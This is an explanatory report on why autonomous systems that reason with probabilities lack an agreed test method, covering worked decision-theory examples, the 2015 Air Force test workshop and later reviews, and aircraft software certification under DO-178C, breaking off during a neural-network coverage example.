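# Why there is no agreed method for testing autonomous systems that reason with probabilities

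## What a probabilistic decision component is, and what a test of one must show

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions in surroundings its designers could not fully describe in advance. Examples include driverless cars, drones that find their way around obstacles, and weapons that search for targets. Sensors give such a machine partial and noisy information, so its software works with probabilities. The probabilistic decision component is the part of the system that estimates what is likely to be around the machine and chooses an action based on that estimate. Many of these components contain a learned component, which is software, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data instead of rules written by a programmer.

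Engineers usually test software by supplying an input and comparing the output with the one the specification requires. This works poorly for a component that makes decisions under uncertainty, because chance also affects how a decision turns out, so a single outcome doesn't show whether the decision was sound.

### From sensors to action

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (Cummings, 2017) describes a loop of perception, cognition and action. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect data. Software turns the data into an internal world model, a picture of the surroundings that it must keep updating, and uses it to choose an action. A drone's model can be little more than a map of preferred routes, tall obstacles and no-fly zones, plus radar data on which altitudes are clear. A car needs the position of every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian,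 and a forecast of where each will be in the next few seconds. On-board computers don't have time to calculate all of this exactly, so the car acts on best guesses drawn from probability distributions.

*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), splits the loop into perceiving, reasoning and selecting. Sparrow and colleagues point out that the software makes decisions at every stage, including whether a sensor reading indicates an object, what kind of object it is and how many there are, so a bad action can start anywhere in the loop. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Arizona at night. Writing before investigators had reported, Sparrow and colleagues listed several explanations consistent with the collision. The software might have labelled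 the pedestrian as something harmless, like a plastic bag, or misjudged where the pedestrian was. It might have predicted that the road would be clear by the time the car arrived. Or it might have identified the hazard correctly but left the braking to the human driver, because the designers knew that most such alarms were false. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and only a record of the internal world model before, during and after the crash can distinguish between them. Cummings (2023), in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, traced the death to two design decisions: the car did not alert its safety driver when the vision system struggled to identify a possible threat, and it had no way to detect that the driver was distracted.

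### Probabilistic does not mean unrepeatable

Cummings's 2017 paper also distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones, and much of the discussion of testing relies on this distinction. An automated system follows fixed if–then–else rules and gives the same output for the same input, unless something breaks. An autonomous system reasons probabilistically, estimates the best course of action, and may produce a range of behaviours from the same input. Real machines often have features of both. In an essay for Technology and Society, Cummings cites the Global Hawk, a US Air Force drone that is highly automated but uses a low level of autonomy to land itself at an emergency airfield when it loses contact with its operators.

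The distinction is useful, but it links two properties that don't always occur together, estimating probabilities and varying from run to run. A program that computes a 0.15 chance of a pedestrian and brakes whenever the chance exceeds 0.01 is doing arithmetic, so it will brake every time it gets the same sensor readings from the same starting state. A trained neural network with fixed parameters is repeatable in the same way. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings calls neural nets "nondeterministic by design" and cites the example of a language model that answers the same question differently on a second try. Most of that variation comes from a separate step, which engineers can switch off, where the program draws each next word at random from the probabilities the network has computed.

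Vehicles behave differently from run to run for several reasons. Because of sensor noise, the same scene never produces exactly the same data. Parallel processes finish in a different order, so the internal world model differs slightly when the vehicle makes a decision. Some planning algorithms sample possible futures at random. Some systems also keep learning after release, which is the worst case for a tester because the component in use is no longer the one that passed the test.

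Testers can suppress much of this in simulation. Foretellix's *Checking probabilistic components*, a 2016 post on verifying autonomous vehicles, recommends fixing the seed of every random-number generator and running all parallel work on a single process. Testers can then replay a failure exactly, which makes debugging much easier but doesn't show how often the component's estimates are wrong.

### A worked example

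Take a car approaching a stretch of road where, on one approach in a hundred, there is a pedestrian. Its detector raises an alarm on 90% of the approaches with a pedestrian (the hit rate) and on 5% of the approaches without one (the false-alarm rate). The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones. Over 10,000 approaches the expected counts are:

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
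|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Road empty | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

After an alarm, the probability of a pedestrian is 90/585, or about 0.15. After silence it is 10/9,415, or about 0.001.

The decision to brake also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose failing to brake for a pedestrian counts as a loss of 1,000 units and stopping needlessly counts as a loss of 10. If the probability of a pedestrian is q, the expected loss is 1,000q from driving on and 10(1 − q) from braking. Braking has the lower expected loss when q is above 10/1,010, which is just under 0.01.

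So the car should brake after every alarm. Of those 585 stops, 495 (85%) turn out to be needless, but braking was still the right decision each time. When there is no alarm, the car should drive on, although on ten approaches in 10,000 that correct decision sends it towards somebody. This policy's total loss is 14,950 units, compared with 99,000 for always braking and 100,000 for never braking.

A tester therefore cannot tell from one run whether the component decided correctly. If the test car hits someone, the component may be faulty, or this may be one of the ten collisions expected even from a correct component. The tester must examine the probabilities, how bad each outcome would be, and the rate of failure over many runs.

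Probabilities are hard to check because the important ones are small. Suppose the real hit rate is 0.8 instead of 0.9. Missed pedestrians double from ten to twenty in 10,000 approaches, but in 1,000 approaches they only rise from one to two, which is too small a difference to distinguish from luck. Staging the encounter takes far fewer runs. With a dummy in the road every time, 100 runs should produce about 90 alarms if the hit rate is 0.9 and about 80 if it is 0.8. Cummings describes a test of this kind in the Physics Today interview. The team drove several recent car models at an inflatable dummy at 40 miles per hour, a couple of hundred times, and found that one driver-assistance system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian.

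Staged runs measure only the hit rate. The right decision depends just as much on how often pedestrians are present, which varies from road to road. Suppose the same car is driven past a school gate, where there is a pedestrian on one approach in ten. When the detector reports nothing there, the probability that a pedestrian is present is still about 0.012, which is above the threshold, so the car should brake. A component with the old pedestrian rate built in would wrongly drive on every time this happened, even though its detector was as good as before. This is one reason any claim about such a component needs an operating domain, the stated conditions of place, weather, speed and task in which the system is meant to work.

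How much weight to give each kind of error is a value judgement that measurement cannot settle. Sparrow and colleagues describe how Tesla's designers made this judgement for Autopilot. Radar on a moving car returns many false alarms from stationary objects, so the designers had the system ignore those returns and left the driver to avoid real stationary obstacles. In two incidents, a Tesla on Autopilot ran into a stationary fire truck at 60 miles per hour. Sparrow and colleagues think the system probably behaved as intended. If so, a more thorough test of the radar would have found no fault. Testers would have needed to examine the decision to accept missed obstacles in return for fewer false stops, and whether a human driver could reliably avoid the obstacles the system ignored.

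### Requirements, stages and the missing answer key

Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means showing that the requirements, and the system built to them, suit the real task. A car whose detector meets a required hit rate of 0.9 passes verification on that requirement, but it fails validation if 0.9 is not good enough outside a school.

Military testers also divide their work by stage. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and measure performance under controlled conditions. In operational testing, typical users operate the system in realistic conditions, to inform the decision to field it. Cummings (2023) accepts this order for deterministic systems but considers it unsustainable for systems with embedded AI. Developers update the software continually, a seemingly small change can have unexpected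 effects, and it is unclear which changes are large enough to require retesting.

At either stage the tester needs a test oracle, the rule or source that determines whether the outcome of a test was correct. For a network router the oracle can be a single rule that the data coming out must equal the data that went in, and one violation proves a bug. Foretellix's post explains why cars have no oracle this simple. Almost every rule of driving has exceptions (a car must stay off the pavement, unless it has to swerve there to avoid hitting someone), though programmers can write these out with enough patience. The harder problem is that a probabilistic component is not expected to be right every time. Suppose that drifting out of lane once every 100 miles is acceptable. No single drift is then an error, so a check for errors would miss a tenfold rise in the rate on hilly roads with the sun ahead.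 An engineer should know about such a rise, especially since it makes two cars in neighbouring lanes a hundred times as likely to drift towards each other.

Testers can keep a separate count for each combination of conditions they have listed. Foretellix called detecting raised rates in unlisted combinations an open research problem. An ordinary bug is easier to detect because a randomly generated test only has to hit the bad combination once.

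The oracle also needs the truth about the surroundings. In simulation the testers already have it, because their own model of the surroundings, the test world model, contains every pedestrian by construction. On a real road someone must establish afterwards what was there. Sparrow and colleagues note that comparing this truth with the internal world model is also awkward, because the machine's database seldom resembles a human picture of the scene, and which errors in it matter depends on the mission. Even a perfect record of where everyone stood does not settle what the car should have done given what its sensors had picked up. IDA's *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* has an appendix on the attributes of a "Normative Oracle" that would support the licensing of such systems.

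### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose testers have a workable oracle, run n trials and see no failure. If the component fails with probability p on each trial, independently, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want no more than a 5% risk of passing a component that bad need

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.05 the right-hand side is 58.4, so 59 clean trials are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below one in twenty. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln 0.05 is close to −3, which gives the rule of thumb n ≈ 3/p. That means about 3,000 clean trials for a failure rate of one in a thousand and three million for one in a million. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7/p. Serious crashes are rare per mile, so by the same formula driverless cars would have to be tested over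 enormous distances.

Two hundred runs at the inflatable dummy without a failure would put a car's failure probability below about 1.5%, but only for that dummy, speed and track. The bound depends on three assumptions, all of which are hard to meet for autonomous systems. The trials must be independent, which 59 passes in the same light are not, and 59 runs of a repeatable component in a simulator with identical settings count as only one trial. The component must stay the same throughout, which frequent updates prevent, and the trials must resemble real use.

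That last condition conflicts with how testers find faults. They load their tests with hard cases to reach rare failures, and Foretellix's author knew of no way to convert the resulting failure rate into the rate on ordinary roads. If the tests contain ten times too many sharp turns, dividing the failure rate by ten does not correct it, because the effects mostly do not scale in proportion. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, recommend going further and feeding a vehicle's software invalid or corrupted data, such as damaged lidar files. In their experience, this commonly exposes defects that extensive field testing has missed. However, it cannot be used to estimate how often the software will fail in service.

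Sampling from real use is also difficult because of the size of the state space, the set of all internal and external situations the system could be in. If driving is divided by whether the road is hilly or flat, whether the sun is ahead, and three bands of speed, there are 12 combinations, and 59 trials without a failure in each makes 708 trials. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give over a million combinations, and establishing the same modest bound in each takes about 62 million trials. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that testers can never try even a representative sample, since nobody is likely to know the distribution to sample from. They exempt simple devices such as anti-lock brakes, which compare one well-understood sensor reading with a threshold and can be tested well by ordinary methods.

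Testers usually measure their progress by coverage, which means little unless they specify what is being covered. A test campaign can execute every line of a car's code without the car ever meeting a cyclist at dusk. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) propose measuring situation coverage, the range of situations in which testers have tried a robot. Because situation coverage can be expressed as a number, software can automatically generate tests to increase it. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that determining how much confidence a high score justifies is a separate problem.

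### What an agreed method would be

In a 2023 paper, Cummings finds "little-to-no consensus" on how to test systems with embedded AI, how much simulation should count, and what performance is good enough where lives are at stake. According to the essay in Technology and Society, certification is unsolved for both military and civilian systems because they rely on probabilistic reasoning, and engineers "do not know how to test these systems" for possible errors. The problem was the subject of a 2015 workshop at the Air Force Institute of Technology, and the report on it came out in 2016.

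One researcher's repeated verdict is weak support for a claim about several industries, but others who work on the problem describe it in similar terms. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), on developmental test and evaluation, still calls the challenges of removing human operators "novel". *LINA’s testing infrastructure enables AI to take-off in unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs)*, a 2026 article about a Swiss test site for drones, argues that traditional certification needs updating for adaptive, data-driven systems. Cummings acknowledges progress and mentions Waymo's published account of how it tests collision avoidance in its driverless cars, but objects that such work is narrow and that nobody has shown how to extend it to other systems or make it an industry standard.

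Agreement on a test method would not require exhaustive testing. Sparrow and colleagues point to systems containing explosives, which the armed forces field when the chance of a catastrophic failure, estimated by analysis, is below one in a million or one in ten million. Nobody runs the millions of trials needed to confirm such a figure. The developers present an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and the people responsible accept it.

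To agree on a method in that sense, a field needs accepted evidence, an accepted threshold, and an authority that accepts both. For the car in the example, that means settling whether simulated pedestrians count as evidence and how much weight they carry, whether missing ten pedestrians in 10,000 approaches is tolerable, and who has the power to approve the answers. Cummings suggests requiring autonomous weapons to perform better than humans would in similar circumstances, under international standards that do not yet exist. The 2023 paper adds that an acceptable risk for a self-driving tank may be very different from one for a family car, so a threshold accepted throughout one field might not be useful in another. IDA has proposed a certifying body that would license each system only within the limits its tests had identified.

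## The 2015 workshop at the Air Force Institute of Technology and its 2016 report

The Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school in Ohio, hosts a Pentagon centre that helps weapons programmes plan tests and analyse the results statistically. On 24 and 25 August 2015 this centre, the Scientific Test and Analysis Techniques Center of Excellence, held a workshop on testing autonomous systems. The Pentagon's developmental-test office, now called Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments (DTE&A), paid for it. According to *Autonomous Systems*, a page on DTE&A's website, the purpose was to identify the challenges. The organisers asked people from the defence test community to look ahead to 2025. Darryl Ahner and Carl Parson wrote up the results in *Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems* (2016).

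The workshop built on two earlier documents. In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, published a study of military autonomy. The board wanted programmes to keep autonomy software separate from the vehicle it controls, and it wanted new techniques for developmental and operational testing. In 2015 a Pentagon working group followed with an investment strategy for research on the subject. Its goals included better tools for writing requirements, evidence that accumulates from one stage of testing to the next, run-time assurance (a separately verified monitor that can override the controller) and assurance cases.

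The workshop's participants largely agreed on the challenges, but Ahner and Parson mostly had to list gaps in the methods for meeting them. In *Overcoming the Challenges in Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Ahner, Parson and colleagues (2018) again counted eight challenges, identified gaps in requirements, processes and methods, and called for more research on testing itself.

### The eight challenges

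The eight areas are requirements and measures, test infrastructure and personnel, design for test, test adequacy and integration, the testing continuum, safety and cybersecurity, human–system teaming, and testing after acceptance. Participants recognised test adequacy, or how much testing is enough, more widely than any other area.

Autonomy makes the old problems of safety, cybersecurity and teaming harder. Test ranges have always relied on the training and common sense of equipment operators. An autonomous system makes many of the operator's routine decisions itself, at a stage of development when its software probably still contains serious bugs. It also gives attackers new targets. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), a second IDA study, gives the example of an enemy who repeatedly triggers a drone's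 collision avoidance by creating the illusion of nearby objects. A human pilot would be harder to fool this way.

Teaming is difficult to test because the result depends on the person as well as the machine. Sparrow and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Chen and Barnes in which a planning program called RoboLeader helped people guide a convoy of robots. In one condition the program only announced that it recommended a new route. In a second it added the reason, such as dense fog, and in a third it also gave the time it had received the information. People and program together did best in the second condition. With less information people could not judge the advice, and with more they became overloaded and complacent. A test of the route planner alone would have given the same result in all three conditions.

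### The decision as the thing under test

Ahner and Parson use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to describe what a test must examine. The system has a set of possible actions. The world is in one of several states, and the system does not know which. Each action in each state leads to an outcome with a utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is. Resources such as fuel and time limit the actions available. The system can also gather information about the state before acting, at a cost.

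If p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(a, s) is the utility of taking action a in that state, then the expected utility of the action is

U(a) = Σ p(s) u(a, s), summed over all states s.

The best action is the one with the highest expected utility among those the available resources allow. Gathering information first is worthwhile if the expected utility of choosing afterwards, minus the utility lost in gathering the information, is higher than the expected utility of choosing now.

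Information is the easiest of these elements for a tester to overlook. The car described earlier has a detector that raises an alarm on 585 of 10,000 approaches, 495 of them with nobody on the road. Suppose the car could also slow slightly and take a second look that always settles whether someone is there. Braking at once after an alarm carries an average loss of about 8.5 units, because 495 of the 585 stops are needless and each of those loses 10 units. Driving on after silence carries an average loss of about 1.06 units, because there are ten collisions, at 1,000 units each, over 9,415 approaches. A second look is worth taking only if it loses less than the average loss it would prevent. If it loses 2 units, the car should look again after every alarm and never after silence. A tester who scored only the final choice to brake or drive on would give full marks to a car that wasted time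 on a second look at every empty road.

As with the Uber crash, different faults can lead to the same bad outcome, and this description gives testers no way to identify which one occurred. It also works only if someone can write down the utilities, which for a weapon means putting a number on how bad it is to hit the wrong target.

### How much testing is enough

Design of experiments is the established way to decide which conditions to test. It is a branch of statistics for choosing combinations of conditions so that testers learn as much as possible from a few runs. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a later IDA study, divides test planning into four steps: identifying the system's tasks, identifying measurable outcomes for those tasks, identifying the conditions likely to affect the outcomes, and choosing a set of test points from which testers can infer performance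 across the conditions. Porter and colleagues hold that the four steps still apply to autonomous systems, but that autonomy makes the standard techniques for carrying them out less effective.

Suppose testers want to know how far away a car detects a dummy. They choose three conditions, which statisticians call factors, and give each one two levels. All the combinations would take eight runs, but a standard design needs only four. The distances here are invented:

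| Run | Light | Road | Dummy | Detection distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Moving | 60 m |
| 2 | Night | Dry | Still | 60 m |
| 3 | Day | Wet | Still | 60 m |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Moving | 20 m |

The two night runs include one dry and one wet road, and one still and one moving dummy, as do the two day runs. Comparing the night and day averages should therefore isolate the effect of light. The average detection distance is 40 metres at night and 60 metres by day. The comparisons for road and dummy show the same 20-metre difference, so the analyst concludes that darkness, a wet road and a moving dummy each reduce the detection distance by 20 metres.

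That conclusion is sound only if the factors act separately. Suppose the real cause is headlight glare, which occurs only at night on a wet road and cuts the distance to 20 metres whether or not the dummy moves. The four runs would give the same figures. The analyst would blame the dummy's movement, which has no effect, and predict 40 metres for a still dummy on a wet road at night, twice the true distance.

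Running all eight combinations would expose the glare. Testing every combination of twenty factors would take over a million runs, while a design with 24 runs can estimate only the average effect of each factor. Designs of intermediate size can detect the joint effect of two factors if they assume that larger combinations hardly matter. Physics often justifies that assumption for an aircraft wing or a radar, but there is less reason to believe it for a learned component, because a small change in the input can sometimes change the output abruptly.

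Ahner and Parson accordingly call these methods valuable but perhaps not sufficient. Haugh and colleagues are more definite in the 2018 IDA studies, where they say that traditional design of experiments cannot provide the assurance needed when a system has a huge and highly nonlinear state space and the failures that matter are rare and serious. The technique is good at estimating how conditions affect average performance, but a failure that occurs once in a million runs barely changes an average. It remains useful for the many questions about averages, such as whether a drone finds its targets more slowly in fog.

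Random sampling does not solve the problem either because, as Sparrow and colleagues pointed out, testers seldom know how often each situation will occur in use. Suppose testers know exactly that a component fails once in 100 encounters in rain at dusk and once in 100,000 in all other conditions. If rain at dusk makes up 1% of encounters, the overall failure rate is about one in 9,100. If it makes up 10%, the rate is about one in 1,000. Testers cannot tell from the test results which figure applies. An enemy who learned of the weakness could also raise the failure rate by attacking in rain at dusk.

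One response is to search for failures instead of sampling. In adversarial testing, software looks for the scenarios in which the system is most likely to perform badly and concentrates the tests there. Haugh and colleagues suggest treating the simulated surroundings as a game opponent that learns by trial and error how to defeat the system. They also describe an existing prototype, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which runs the autonomy software in a virtual environment and looks for conditions where it performs poorly or where a small change in input has a large effect. Testers use the results to decide which physical tests to run first, then use those tests to correct the simulation.

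Such a search finds faults far more efficiently than random trials, but someone who knows the task must then judge how much each fault matters. Haugh and colleagues give the example of a weakness that appears only in heavy rain below −40°C, which nobody needs to fix because those conditions don't occur together. When the conditions could occur, testers must estimate how likely they are, which requires the distribution they lacked at the start.

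### Systems that learn, and events that must never happen

All these methods assume that a test can be repeated. This assumption fails for a system that learns during operation, because each run can change the component tested in the next. If a drone hits a cable on its first attempt and avoids it on its second, testers can't treat the two flights as samples of the same failure rate. The order of the tests also matters, since a drone that meets the cable after a week of flying over open fields may behave differently from one that meets it on the first day.

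The participants were also concerned about negative learning, in which experience makes a system worse. This can happen even when the code is correct. Suppose the car in the earlier example keeps the same detector but follows the rules of probability to update its estimate of how often pedestrians are present. It spends several months on a motorway, where there is a pedestrian on one approach in 10,000, and learns that rate correctly. The probability that somebody is there after an alarm is now only 0.0018, which is below the braking threshold of just under 0.01, so the car correctly stops braking for alarms. When it returns to the original road, it does not brake for alarms until it has relearned the old rate, and in that time it hits people on 100 approaches in 10,000 instead of ten.

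Sparrow and colleagues propose that testers ask whether any learned behaviour improves performance in the situation that prompted it, and whether it reduces performance elsewhere. The car passes the first check but fails the second. They also mention the precaution of letting a fielded system learn but act on what it has learned only after people have examined the changes. This would restore a fixed component for each round of tests, but it would lose the quick adaptation that makes learning attractive, for example in software that defends networks against cyberattacks faster than people can respond.

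Negative requirements, which state what must not happen, such as a weapon firing on friendly troops, are also difficult to test. A successful demonstration is at least some evidence that a system can do something it must do. But trials in which the forbidden event doesn't occur only put an upper limit on its probability, and no number of trials can bring that limit to zero.

Engineers can sometimes do better with formal methods, in which they write a property in mathematical form and prove that the software always satisfies it. Haugh and colleagues' examples include a weapon that cannot fire while its turret is rotating and an action-selection component that can never enter an infinite loop. These methods work only on software of limited size, and they cannot express or prove every property testers care about. Any change to the software may also invalidate the proof.

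When engineers verify a probabilistic decision component, the property they choose to prove matters as much as the size of the software. The machine can measure directly whether its turret is rotating, but its perception software must infer whether a person is a friendly soldier. Even if engineers prove that the weapon never fires at anything it has classified as friendly, it could still fire at a friendly soldier misclassified as an enemy. The proof covers the step from the internal world model to the action, so tests must still establish how often that model is wrong.

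### Access to the internal world model

To find such errors, testers have to see how the machine interpreted the situation. Ahner and Parson propose building in a test interface that would let testers read the system's internal states during a trial. This is the challenge called design for test, and work on it has to start early. If designers leave the interface out, the information may no longer exist in a usable form by the time testers ask for it, or the on-board computer may have no spare capacity to record it.

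The report calls for world models of the test range that supply the true state of the surroundings, for comparison with the machine's internal world model. In practice, such a test world model would be a record of where every vehicle, person and obstacle was at each moment, taken from surveys and tracking equipment. It serves as part of the test oracle. If it shows a truck where the machine's internal model shows empty ground, the fault lies in perception. If both models show the truck and the machine drives into it anyway, the fault lies in a later stage of processing. Engineers can also use a test world model to generate tests, as later researchers did with Petri nets, a kind of diagram of states and events.

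Sparrow and colleagues distinguish an incorrect world model, which conflicts with the truth, from an incomplete one, which may contain nothing false but lacks information needed for a decision. Their example is a car that decides how to brake from the grip it senses at its wheels. In icy conditions it might also need the temperature, the recent weather or a database of road surfaces. Comparing the car's internal world model with the range model item by item would reveal no error, because everything in the car's model is true. Developers need to discover the gap early because fixing it may require another sensor.

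Haugh and colleagues call the measurement of internal states cognitive instrumentation and consider it essential. They also discuss systems that report the reasons for their own actions, but testers would still need to measure internal states to check that those reports were accurate. Raw measurements don't explain a system's behaviour by themselves. It takes many steps to get from a list of the weights in one layer of a neural network to the conclusion that the network seems to recognise cats by their ears and colouring.

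Some of the obstacles are contractual. Porter and colleagues report that proprietary restrictions had already made several otherwise transparent systems black boxes to testers. They recommend that the Pentagon secure the rights to the decision software and the data it generates, and that developers build in data-recording equipment. They argue that without some understanding of how a system reaches its decisions, testers cannot infer anything about untested scenarios. That claim is too strong when testers can sample representative conditions, but they usually can't do so for autonomous systems.

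### Testing with no separate test phase

Ahner and Parson recommend sequential, progressive testing. In sequential testing, the results of each test determine the next one, so testers shift their effort towards conditions where performance is poor or uncertain. In progressive testing, the system moves from easy, safe conditions to harder, more realistic ones as evidence builds up. Testing starts during design and continues after the armed forces have accepted the system, with no separate phase for passing or failing a finished product.

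This suits software that developers keep changing, but it makes the evidence harder to combine. Suppose testers run 20 trials on each of three successive versions of a component and see no failures. If they pool all 60 trials, they can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 5%. If they count only the 20 trials of the latest version, they can claim with the same confidence only that it is below about 14%. Pooling is legitimate if no update made the component worse, but testers can hardly know that about a learned component without repeating the earlier tests. An agreed method would need a rule for how much old evidence counts after an update.

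Porter and colleagues suggest a form of progressive testing for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. They compare it to the training of junior doctors. The armed forces would train the system in all its skills but at first let it use only the least risky one, under supervision. During exercises and missions, the system would record what it would have done with its riskier skills. As the records showed that it could use these skills safely and competently, commanders would let it use more of them and supervise it less.

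The system would make these silent decisions in real conditions, which eases the problem of the unknown distribution. However, a decision that nobody carries out has no consequences to observe. If the system would have turned left where the human driver turned right, the record can't show how other people would have reacted to the left turn. The plan resembles IDA's licensing proposal.

### What later reviews confirmed and changed

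Haugh and colleagues list ten challenges, many of which match the workshop's, taken from training materials that the Pentagon was then preparing. The ten include measuring machine thinking, comparing the machine's models with reality, safety, exploitable vulnerabilities, human trust, changes after fielding, and emergent behaviour, meaning unexpected effects when systems interact with each other or with complex surroundings.

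The clearest change of emphasis is that Haugh and colleagues treat the verification and validation of training data as a challenge in its own right, because a learned component reproduces the flaws in its training data. They cite image-analysis software that was supposed to tell US from Russian military equipment but had learned to tell brightly lit pictures from darker ones. Such a component can pass every test if the test images come from the same collection as the training images. A review of the data could catch the fault before anyone ran the software. Haugh and colleagues compare such checks to the accreditation that the Pentagon already requires for simulations, but describe research on checking training data as just beginning.

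DTE&A sponsored two more workshops, in 2019 and 2022. By then the purpose had shifted from identifying challenges to collecting lessons learned and best practices, and the centre that ran the 2015 workshop now leads an effort to gather them from across the Pentagon and beyond. This is practical progress, but a programme that learns what worked for others still doesn't know what evidence would be enough for its own system.

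Even finding the systems that need new methods was difficult. According to Porter and colleagues, the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes to report whether they involved AI. None said they did, although the centre itself counted several hundred. Budgets or politics may have influenced the responses, but Porter and colleagues also blame the lack of an agreed definition. They propose treating anything as relevant if it uses information about its environment to make decisions within a specific task.

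The most thorough outside check came from a National Academies committee that the Air Force had asked to study the problem. Its report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), found that the service's testing of AI had relied largely on "ad hoc and bespoke" processes. The lack of formal guidance had made it difficult for the committee to assess current methods. Federal News Network reported that the committee considered the difficulty common across federal agencies.

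"Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems," the third chapter of the National Academies' 2023 study, explains why the traditional test sequence does not work for AI in Department of the Air Force (DAF) systems. An aircraft that passes developmental testing moves on to operational testing, and if it fails there, it returns to developmental testing. Some years after it enters service, the Air Force declares it fully operational and testing ends. Testing an AI model has no comparable end point, because the model is certain to meet conditions missing from its training data. Developers then retrain it, and testers must check the new model in both the old and new conditions.

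That conclusion supports the workshop's recommendation to do without a separate test phase. The chapter adds that this would require aircraft to record sensor data in a form suitable for training and send it to the developers. Commercial tools for this cycle often assume a constant, fast connection to the cloud, which units near a conflict may not have. Qualified people would therefore have to do some of the retraining and retesting in the field.

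The committee concluded that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI capabilities or for acquiring and sustaining them. It based this partly on presentations by the service's own test leaders, one of whom said, "We are not classically trained to do this". This is good evidence about the Air Force but weaker evidence about industry, where the committee found that test methods had developed along with commercial products. Better tools would also not solve what the committee called a fundamental and persistent challenge, knowing what requirements to test an AI system against. The eight challenges from the 2015 workshop had included requirements and measures.

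## Aircraft software certification and the learned component

Civil aviation already has a standard, repeatable process for approving software, which the 2023 review found the US Air Force lacked. Its central document is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way of meeting their rules.

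Developers who follow DO-178C show that every requirement leads to code, that every piece of code serves a requirement, and that their tests have exercised the code. They do not have to measure how often the software fails. A learned component breaks the link between requirement and code, because no programmer writes the numbers that determine its behaviour.

### From requirement to code and back

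Engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out what would happen if each one failed, and give the software that performs it a level from A to E. The level determines how much evidence they must produce. Part of that evidence is structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have run.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Modified condition/decision coverage |
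| B | Hazardous | Decision coverage |
| C | Major | Statement coverage |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

For example, an aircraft might have a horn that warns pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. The system requirement might be that the aircraft warns the crew when it is low and the landing gear is not down. Engineers refine this into a software requirement precise enough to program from: the horn must sound if the height is below 500 feet and the gear is up, or if the crew presses the test button. A programmer writes the code, and testers write tests from the requirement without looking at the code, so that they don't copy the programmer's misunderstandings.

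Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe how engineers must link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines, and the results. Engineers record these links in both directions so that they can trace forwards to find requirements that nobody has implemented and backwards to find code that meets no requirement.

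Structural coverage checks the chain starting with the code. If the tests never run a line of code, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

### Four tests for three conditions

Statement coverage means the tests have run every line. Decision coverage means every decision in the code has come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself.

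The horn's decision is "(A and B) or C", where A means the aircraft is low, B means the gear is up and C means the crew is pressing the test button. Four tests are enough:

| Test | A: low | B: gear up | C: button | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Sounds |
| 2 | False | True | False | Silent |
| 3 | True | False | False | Silent |
| 4 | True | False | True | Sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes, so A affects the result on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 show it for C. Three tests would not be enough. A can affect the result only when B is true and C is false, which requires tests 1 and 2. B can affect it only when A is true and C is false, which adds test 3. C is false in all three, so a fourth test is needed to show its effect.

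Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy decision coverage. But if a programmer forgot about the gear and wrote "A or C", the code would pass both tests, and the horn would sound on every normal landing. Test 3 catches the mistake. For a decision with 20 separate conditions, MC/DC can need as few as 21 tests, instead of the more than one million needed to cover every combination.

Code can pass tests that meet MC/DC and still be wrong. If the programmer had used an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one side is true, instead of an ordinary "or", the program would pass all four tests. But pressing the test button while the aircraft was low with the gear up would silence the horn. A reviewer comparing the line with its requirement could spot the error. The process is strong because it combines tests with code that people can read.

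### The same horn as a neural network

A very small neural network can do the same job. Let each input be 1 for true and 0 for false, and let the network calculate

h₁ = max(0, A + B − 1) and h₂ = max(0, C).

The horn sounds if h₁ + h₂ is above 0.5. This gives the right answer for all eight combinations of inputs.

The program that runs the network is a short loop. It multiplies the inputs by stored weights, adds a stored offset, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. A final line compares the total with 0.5. Each decision in the program contains only one condition, so two tests achieve full MC/DC. In the first, A and B are true and C is false, so h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. The loop's decision therefore takes both outcomes, and the horn sounds. In the second, all three inputs are false and the horn stays silent.

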